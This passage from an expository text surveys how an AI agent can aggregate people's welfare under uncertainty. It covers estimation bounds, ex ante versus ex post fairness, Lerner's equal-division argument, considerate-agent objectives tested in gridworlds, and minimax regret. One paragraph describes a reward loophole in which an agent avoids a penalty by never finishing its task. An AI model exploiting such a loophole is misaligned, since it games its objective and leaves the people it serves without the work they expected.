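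Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ (delta) of the truth, any option the method selects would also survive with the true utilities, provided that the tolerance may vary between ε − 2δ and ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, that range is 0.048 to 0.052. The choice is therefore defensible under almost the same standard, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much a group can lose.

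### Errors that change who receives help

Many errors make no difference when the agent only has to decide who receives help. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies an administrator who can give aid to a fixed number of people and wants to maximise total welfare. Aid raises each recipient's welfare by the same amount, except that people near the top of the welfare scale gain less, so the administrator helps those who seem least likely to be there.

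Jacobsen and Kohli prove an upper limit on the welfare lost in this way. Only estimation errors about people who wrongly receive aid or wrongly miss out add to this limit. Suppose 20 people out of 100 can receive aid. Mistaking the neediest person for the tenth neediest does no harm, because she receives aid either way. Confusing the 20th neediest with the 21st changes who receives it, but the loss is small if both are about equally likely to benefit.

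An administrator may add errors deliberately to protect privacy, because receiving aid can reveal that someone is poor. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to limit what others can learn about any individual. If the administrator gives aid to whole neighbourhoods, Jacobsen and Kohli's formula gives an upper bound on the loss from this noise. With 100 recipients in a population of 1,000, and errors of at most 2 percentage points in each neighbourhood's share of well-off people, the extra loss is at most 2 × 100 × 0.02 = 4 times what one person can gain from aid.

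The level of privacy has little effect on whether the administrator should target individuals or neighbourhoods. Targeting neighbourhoods is more efficient when the budget is small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high or individual welfare is hard to predict. These conclusions apply when group welfare is the sum of individual welfare. Under maximin, wrongly excluding the worst-off person would leave the group's welfare unchanged however many others received aid.

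### Guarantees for an agent that plans ahead

Berdoz and Wattenhofer ask how accurate an AI policymaker's information has to be before anyone can guarantee good decisions. They call a policy *probably approximately aligned* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare it can expect to achieve over time is within ε of the best possible. They prove that such policies exist for any power mean except the minimum and maximum, and describe one that works in four steps:

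1. A *world model*, which predicts the effects of actions, generates situations that each action could lead to.
2. A random sample of n out of N people report their utility in each predicted situation.
3. The agent combines the answers with a power mean.
4. It repeats this for several steps into the future, gives later welfare less weight, and chooses the action with the highest total.

The sample can be small if the agent maximises the average. For utilities between 0 and 10, asking 300 of 10,000 people keeps the chance that the estimated average is off by a point or more below 0.5%. In a very large group, the same method of proof requires roughly six times as many answers for Nash welfare if no utility is below 1, and about 26 times as many if utilities can be as low as 0.1. The 300 answers are nearly useless for estimating the minimum. If one person is worse off than everyone else, the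 sample misses that person 97% of the time, which is why Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude the minimum from their guarantee.

The world model is a bigger obstacle. Suppose utilities again range from 0 to 10, each step counts 10% less than the one before, and the designer accepts a loss of up to a tenth of the possible range of total welfare. If the model gives an event a 50% chance, the theorem requires the true probability to be between about 49.975% and 50.025%. A less accurate model might still lead to good decisions, but the theorem would not guarantee them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

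They therefore propose a weaker standard, under which a policy is *safe* if it very probably avoids actions that would make an acceptable level of welfare unachievable, even with the best later decisions. A designer can apply this test to any AI system by blocking the actions that fail it. The test includes a safety margin, which grows if the world model is less accurate or fewer people answer. Poor information therefore makes the agent more cautious, whereas reducing λ would make it give the group's welfare less weight. If the information is bad enough, every action fails the test and the agent stops acting.

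Both guarantees assume that the group and its preferences stay the same, that people can judge an entire predicted situation, and that the designer knows an upper limit on the world model's inaccuracy. Nobody can measure that inaccuracy exactly without knowing the true probabilities. The guarantees also treat people's answers as their true utilities, so they cover the risk that the 300 people sampled are unrepresentative, but not the risk that Wen is among them and reports a 7 when her utility is 1.

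## What should the agent maximise when it is unsure of others' utilities?

An agent that knows its estimates of others' utilities may be wrong can assign probabilities to possible values instead of using a single estimate for each person. It then has to combine utilities across people and across possibilities, and the order in which it does this can change its choice.

The order of adding utilities and taking expectations makes no difference to the utilitarian sum, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The assistant therefore needs only each person's expected utility. It doesn't need to know how uncertain that utility is, or whether Tomas tends to do well when Wen does badly.

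With the minimum, the order matters. The agent can work out each person's expected utility and take the lowest, which gives the *minimum expectation*. Or it can take the lowest utility in each possible result and average those, which gives the *expected minimum*. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares the same two objectives for costs, in problems about where to put a facility. Suppose one early slot is left, and it is worth 1 to whichever of Tomas and Wen gets it:

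| Method | Expected sum | Minimum expectation | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the slot to Tomas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, but however it lands, somebody ends up with 0. An *ex ante* rule measures fairness by people's expected utilities before the uncertainty resolves, while an *ex post* rule measures it by the utilities they end up with.

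The same choice arises when the uncertainty lies only in the assistant's knowledge. Suppose a new schedule would give one colleague 10 and the other 0, and the assistant has no idea which. Each has an expected utility of 5, so the schedule looks equal ex ante. But if Wen has a deadline that the assistant doesn't know about, she was always going to get 0, whereas a coin toss would have given her an even chance of getting 10.

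### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's theorem using an example like the early slot. He targeted *independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory which implies that replacing a possible result of a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble's value unchanged. Suppose giving the slot to Tomas is as good overall as giving it to Wen. Then replacing "Wen gets it" with "Tomas gets it" in the coin toss doesn't change its value, so the coin toss is only as good as giving Tomas the slot outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the other person a "fair shake", a phrase quoted in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart, 2021).

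Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen answered in 1976 that a higher standard of rationality need not include the independence axiom. Harsanyi's reply seems to assume what Diamond disputed, but Sen also thought that Diamond's example showed only that independence should sometimes fail.

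Societies use both standards of fairness. Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?* that Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax, which is equal treatment ex post. Random tax audits and jury service treat people equally only ex ante, as the Vietnam draft lottery did.

### Problems with both approaches

An agent that maximises the minimum expected utility can keep postponing its decision forever. If the assistant tosses the coin and Tomas wins, handing him the slot gives Wen an expected utility of 0, while a second toss would give her 0.5, so the assistant tosses again. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so it would never hand over the slot. Roger Myerson raised this *timing effect* in 1981. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that the agent can calculate expected utilities at one relevant moment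 and let later decisions depend on what has already happened, so it has no reason to toss again once Wen has had her chance. The designer must still decide which moment is relevant, for example whether a toss that Wen lost last week counts.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) raises a different problem, using the example of a change in climate that will harm either the low latitudes or the extreme ones and benefit the other. Either result would be much worse overall than no change, but nobody's expected utility falls because everyone might gain. Ex ante egalitarianism therefore treats the change as harmless. The assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the current schedule gives Tomas and Wen a utility of 4 each, and a new one would give them either (9, 0) or (0, 9) with equal probability. The lowest expected utility rises from 4 to 4.5, so the assistant switches.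 If it had known which result would occur, it would have rejected the new schedule either way.

Ex post rules can fail in the opposite way. The prioritarian assistant that averaged square roots denied Wen a coin toss that was better for her. Fleurbaey objects that such rules also override the attitudes to risk of a whole group, even when no inequality can arise. In the following example, each uncertain option has two equally likely results:

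| Option | Utilities of Tomas and Wen | Minimum expectation | Expected average of square roots | Fleurbaey's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| Shared luck | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Opposite luck | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Shared luck gives both people a higher expected utility than certainty does, and it leaves them equally well off whatever happens. The square-root rule still ranks certainty higher, which is a mistake. Ranking by the minimum expectation leads to the opposite mistake, because it places opposite luck no lower than shared luck.

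Fleurbaey's method uses the *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With square roots, it is

e = ((√u₁ + … + √uₙ) / n)²

This is the power mean with p = 0.5. For (9, 1), it is ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4. The agent calculates this mean for each possible result and maximises its expected value, so the agent ranks shared luck first, certainty second and opposite luck last.

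Fleurbaey derives the method from three conditions:

1. An option is better if its result is better in every possible situation.
2. If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the option with the higher expected utility is better.
3. If there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better overall.

These conditions do not determine how much weight to give inequality. The expected minimum also satisfies them, as does the expected average, which gives inequality no weight.

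The method violates separability, since the choice it recommends for one person can depend on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the assistant must choose for Wen between a certain utility of 4.5 and a coin toss for 9 or 1, and neither option affects Rosa. If Rosa has 1, the coin toss scores 2.5 and the certain option 2.44, so the assistant chooses the coin toss. If Rosa has 9, the scores are 6.5 and 6.56, so it chooses the certain option. Fleurbaey considers this a practical drawback, since a society planning for the future would have to consider how well off past generations were.

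Diamond's coin toss still scores the same as giving Tomas the slot, because one person has 1 and the other 0 in every case. Fleurbaey answers that if a fair chance matters, the utilities should already include it. Losing a fair toss might be worth 0.2 to Wen or Tomas, while being passed over is worth 0. The expected minimum is then 0.2 for the coin toss and 0 for giving Tomas the slot, so the assistant tosses the coin. This lets the assistant keep the rule, but it now has to estimate how much a lost chance is worth to each person.

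### The equal-ignorance argument

When the agent can divide a resource among people, its uncertainty about their utilities can be a reason to divide it equally. Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that a planner who wants to maximise total satisfaction but cannot tell who gains most from income should give everyone the same amount.

Suppose Tomas and Wen share 10 hours of computer time. For one of them, x hours are worth √x, and for the other they are worth 2√x. The assistant aims to maximise the sum of these two values but does not know which person values the time more.

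| What the assistant does | Division | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knows who gains more and gives them more | 8 and 2 | 7.07 |
| Divides the time equally | 5 and 5 | 6.71 |
| Guesses who gains more, with a 50% chance of being right | 8 and 2 | 6.36 on average |

Compared with an equal split, a correct guess raises the sum by 0.36 and a wrong one lowers it by 1.05. The loss is larger because each extra hour a person gets is worth less to them than the one before.

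With some evidence about who gains more, the assistant should move only a little away from an equal split. If it is 60% confident that Wen gains more, x hours are worth an expected (0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1)√x = 1.6√x to her and 1.4√x to Tomas. The best division is then in the ratio 1.6² to 1.4², or about 5.66 hours to 4.34, which raises the expected sum by less than 0.02 above an equal split. If the assistant gave Wen 8 hours, as though it were certain, the expected sum would fall to 6.51. Giving her 8 hours beats an equal split only if the assistant is at least 74% confident. Asking both people could raise the expected sum by up to 0.36 if they answered honestly.

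Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, extended the argument beyond the sum. In Stewart's account of Sen's version, an equal division maximises expected welfare under four assumptions:

- The total amount to divide is fixed.
- No extra unit is worth more to a person than the one before.
- The welfare function treats everyone alike, never falls when someone gains, and is *concave*, which means that averaging two lists of utilities never gives less welfare than the average of their two scores.
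- Each person is equally likely to have each of the possible utility functions.

The minimum satisfies the third assumption, so the argument applies to maximin too. If the assistant knew which person gained less from each hour, under maximin it would reverse the utilitarian division and give that person 8 hours. Both people would then have a utility of 2.83. If the assistant has to guess who that person is, the minimum utility averages 2.12, while an equal split guarantees a minimum of 2.24. Maximin therefore recommends an equal split when the assistant cannot tell who gains less, as the utilitarian rule does.

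The assumption of diminishing value often fails for computer time. If each person has a single job that needs all 10 hours, an equal split is useless to both. The hours are then effectively indivisible, so the assistant again faces Diamond's choice between tossing a coin for them and simply giving them all to one person.

### Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

Critics of Lerner concentrated on the fourth assumption. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". An assistant that knows nothing about Tomas and Wen cannot conclude from its ignorance that each is 50% likely to gain more.

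One option is for the agent to ignore the probabilities and compare divisions by the lowest total welfare each could produce. An 8 to 2 split could produce a total as low as 5.66, while an equal split produces 6.71 regardless of which person has which utility function. Sen proved that, under similar assumptions, an equal split maximises this minimum.

Stewart instead represents complete ignorance by the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1. He then tests six decision rules that extend expected utility to sets of probabilities. Five of them always permit an equal division. The exception is an optimistic rule that judges each option by its most favourable probability.

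However, a rule can permit an equal division without requiring it. In Stewart's example, two people share $100, and an amount x is worth x to one and √x to the other. Equal shares give a total utility of about 57. Giving one person $99.75 and the other $0.25 gives about 100 if the first person is the one with utility x, and about 10 if not. Several of the rules also permit this unequal division, because it is better than an equal split under some of the probabilities. Only the two most cautious rules require the equal split, and only if the welfare function itself has some aversion to inequality. So Little was wrong to claim that nothing follows from ignorance, but what follows depends heavily on the decision rule.

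Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, showed that the argument does not need equal probabilities if income is statistically unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy it. If everyone is grouped by capacity, each group then has the same average income. Equalising incomes within a group raises its total utility because its members all gain from money in the same way. Since the groups have the same average income, doing this in every group gives everyone the same income.

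Friedman's main criticism was that Lerner's argument makes equality depend on ignorance. Suppose someone invented a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction, and found that a hundred Americans were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total satisfaction meant giving each of them ten thousand times as much as anyone else. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this. He concluded that equality was the more fundamental goal, and that the argument did not support equality but discredited the goal of maximising satisfaction.

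This criticism applies directly to an agent that learns. An assistant that maximises the sum of utilities would divide computer time equally in its first week, then less and less equally as it found out who gained more from each hour. A designer who objects to that outcome should choose a different welfare function from the start, because maximising the sum leads to equal division only while the assistant doesn't know who gains more.

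Lerner also recognised that the total is not really fixed, since equal incomes may weaken the incentive to produce. Similarly, people sharing the computer might stop making their programs more efficient if any time they saved went to others.

### Four objectives for a considerate agent

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, whose learning agent has a list of possible value functions for others, propose several objectives for it. The agent completes its own task first and leaves the world in a final state s′ for others to use. Each value function V gives the total reward that somebody could expect from that state onwards, and P(V) is its probability. At every step the agent receives its own reward times a caring coefficient α₁. When it finishes, it also receives

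γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. The choice of F determines how the agent handles its uncertainty:

- **Expected value:** F = the sum of P(V) · V(s′) over all the value functions.
- **Worst case:** F = the lowest V(s′) among value functions with a probability above 0.
- **No negative change:** F = the sum of P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better.

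Suppose the assistant has to set up the computer for tomorrow's user, who is 60% likely to be Rosa, 30% likely to be Tomas and 10% likely to be Wen.

| Final setup | Rosa | Tomas | Wen | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Optimise for long jobs | 10 | 7 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| General-purpose setup | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.7 |

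Each objective leads to a different setup. Maximising the worst case gives Wen's needs full weight even though she is unlikely to use the computer, and would still do so if her chance of using it were one in a million. Avoiding negative change protects what people already have, even if the current arrangement is unfair.

The fourth objective distinguishes between people. It gives each person i their own list of possible value functions and their own caring coefficient αᵢ, and replaces α₂ · F(s′) with

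the lowest, over all i, of αᵢ · (person i's expected value in s′)

This is a version of maximin in which the worst-off agent is the one with the lowest expected utility, who may not be the one with the worst possible outcome. Suppose a setup is worth 4 to Tomas and either 1 or 9 to Wen, with equal probability. The worst possible outcome is Wen's 1, but Tomas is the worst-off agent because Wen's expected value is 5.

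The formula averages over what each person might value before it takes the minimum (ex ante), but the agent receives this reward for the state it actually reaches, after any lottery is settled (ex post). A schedule that gives 10 to one colleague and 0 to the other therefore scores 5 when the assistant doesn't know which colleague gets the 10. If the assistant instead tosses a coin for the early slot before it finishes, one person has the slot and the other doesn't, so the score is 0 either way. The objective thus gives a higher score to ignorance about who benefits than to a fair lottery, which is hard to justify.

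The effect of the caring coefficients here depends on whether the values are positive or negative. If they are positive, raising Wen's coefficient makes her look better off, so the agent protects her less. With values of 4 for Wen and 6 for Tomas, doubling Wen's coefficient turns her 4 into 8, and the agent protects Tomas instead. If all the values are negative, as they are when each step carries a penalty, a higher coefficient gives more protection, as one would expect.

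### What the agents did

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the objectives in small *gridworlds*, simulated environments where agents move between squares. In one, agents play with a doll and leave it for the next agent, who loses a point for each step towards it. The expected-value agent put the doll close to most of the others, and the worst-case agent minimised the distance for the agent furthest away. The agent that avoided negative change left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others.

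In another gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent with a caring coefficient of 0 for the owner crossed the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 walked around it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the longer route.

The most detailed results come from a gridworld with a workshop, where two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, then use the only key to enter a factory and make a box. In this test both agents acted at the same time, so the first agent received a share of the second's reward throughout. The first agent learned its behaviour, while the second followed fixed instructions. With α₁ = 1, the rewards were:

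| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. Waiting loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ is above 1. In the socially weighted objective for two agents, these thresholds are λ values of about 0.02 and 1. A very small amount of concern for the second agent therefore produced almost all the benefit, because the selfish behaviour did great harm for a tiny gain.

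More concern can also lower the total. When the agents used the workshop one after the other, the first could give up 12 points to bring extra materials for the second. With a high enough α₂, it did so even though the second agent could have fetched them by giving up 12 points or fewer.

These agents had correct information about what others valued, so the tests show how the objectives make agents behave when the probabilities are right. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to obtain or represent a realistic probability distribution over other people's value functions. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that it may be difficult to set the caring coefficients to correct for this.

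Giving the agent its reward for others' welfare only at the end creates another loophole. If others will do badly whatever the agent does, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step gives a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted and the agent always has some way to finish. An assistant that receives no negative reward for waiting would not meet these conditions.

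The follow-up paper *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the same objectives as a way for AI agents to respect people with different values. It suggests giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected values, as in a rank-weighted sum, or letting the members of each subgroup vote on a shared value function. It reports no new experiments and leaves open how to obtain the probabilities.

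Their paper also describes an objective that needs less information. The agent receives a reward for leaving others able to do tasks they may want to start after it has finished. In the paper's shared kitchen example, the robot chef should not use up all the milk. The agent needs to know how likely it is that someone will want to do each task, but not how much the task is worth to them. In its simplest form, this objective therefore counts a trivial task as much as a vital one.

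### When the agent has no credible probabilities

Suppose the assistant knows only the range in which each person's utility lies. It can still choose a probability distribution and maximise expected welfare, but someone has to find that distribution credible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out two alternatives:

- The *worst-case rule* chooses the option with the highest guaranteed welfare. This is maximin over possible situations instead of people.
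- *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available in the same situation. The difference in welfare is the option's *regret*, and the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) applies all three approaches to a planner who knows how well off people are now and how they voted on a new policy, but not how strongly they feel. Suppose the current schedule gives everyone a welfare of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 70% prefer a new one. Under the new schedule, each supporter's welfare is between 4 and 10, and each opponent's is between 0 and 4. Average welfare is therefore between 0.7 · 4 = 2.8 and 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 = 8.2.

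Under the worst-case rule, the agent keeps the current schedule, because its average of 4 is higher than the new schedule's guaranteed average of 2.8. It would do so even if 99% of people preferred the new schedule, because the guaranteed average would then be 3.96. Under minimax regret, the agent switches, because keeping the current schedule could lose up to 4.2 points, while switching could lose at most 1.2. In this example, it switches whenever more than 40% of people prefer the new schedule. An agent that maximises expected welfare makes the same choice as one using minimax regret if it expects the new average to be 5.5, the midpoint of its range.

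*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats a common criticism that the worst-case rule is unreasonably pessimistic, as in Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago. The rule also favours familiar options, much as an estimated minimum does, but because of missing information rather than random error. But a designer who thinks a loss matters more than a missed gain of the same size may find switching with 41% support reckless.

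Another weakness of minimising the largest regret is that adding an option the agent would never choose can change its decision. Suppose option A gives a welfare of 4 in both of two possible situations, and option B gives 8 in the first and 2 in the second. The largest regret is 4 for A and 2 for B, so the agent chooses B. If option C becomes available, giving 0 in the first situation and 9 in the second, the largest regrets become 5 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so the agent switches to A.

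When the agent can treat people differently, minimax regret often leads it to diversify. Suppose 99 people use a tool that gives each of them a welfare of 4, and a new tool would give all its users either 2 or 8. If a share d of them switch, the average regret is 4(1 − d) if the new tool is good and 2d if it is bad. Minimax regret makes the larger of these as small as possible, which happens at d = 2/3, so 66 people should get the new tool. The worst-case rule would give the new tool to nobody. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), an agent that maximises expected welfare would generally give everyone the same tool.

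If the assistant picks the 66 people by lottery, everyone has the same chance of getting each tool, but some people end up better off than others. Manski describes such diversification as equal treatment ex ante but not ex post. Giving people different tools also serves as an experiment, so the assistant would learn which tool is better and could then give it to everyone.

### When people disagree about the facts

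So far the probabilities have been the agent's own, but the people it serves may hold different beliefs, which makes it hard to respect both their beliefs and their utilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if every individual and the group maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, the group can satisfy the Pareto principle only by adopting one individual's preferences. The only exceptions are when everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utilities.

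The principle is less compelling here than it sounds, because people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. Brandl gives an example that fits the shared computer. Suppose Rosa is 90% sure tonight's repair will succeed, while Tomas is 90% sure it will fail. A risky plan is worth 1 to Rosa and 0 to Tomas if the repair succeeds, and these values are swapped if it fails. A safe plan is worth 0.9 to Rosa and 0.8 to Tomas in either case.

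Both expect 0.9 from the risky plan, given their own beliefs. Rosa is therefore indifferent and Tomas prefers it, so the Pareto principle favours the risky plan. But at most one of them can be right about the repair. If the probability of success is between 20% and 90%, both would be better off in expectation with the safe plan. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker principle in 2004. It applies only when the individuals agree on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. It therefore doesn't cover the risky plan, because the individuals have different beliefs about the repair. Gilboa and his colleagues showed that, under this principle, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities must be a weighted combination of the individuals' probabilities.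 Brandl's further axioms make the weights equal, which gives *belief-averaged relative utilitarianism*. In the example, the average probability of success is 50%. The risky plan scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the safe plan scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the assistant chooses the safe plan.

Equal weights are easier to justify for people's interests than for their beliefs. If Tomas has read the repair log and Rosa has not, averaging their probabilities discards useful evidence. In Fleurbaey's approach, the evaluator instead uses its own best estimate, which may take people's opinions into account. If the assistant has also read the log and puts the chance of success at 15%, the safe plan still has the higher total, although the risky one is slightly better for Tomas in expectation.
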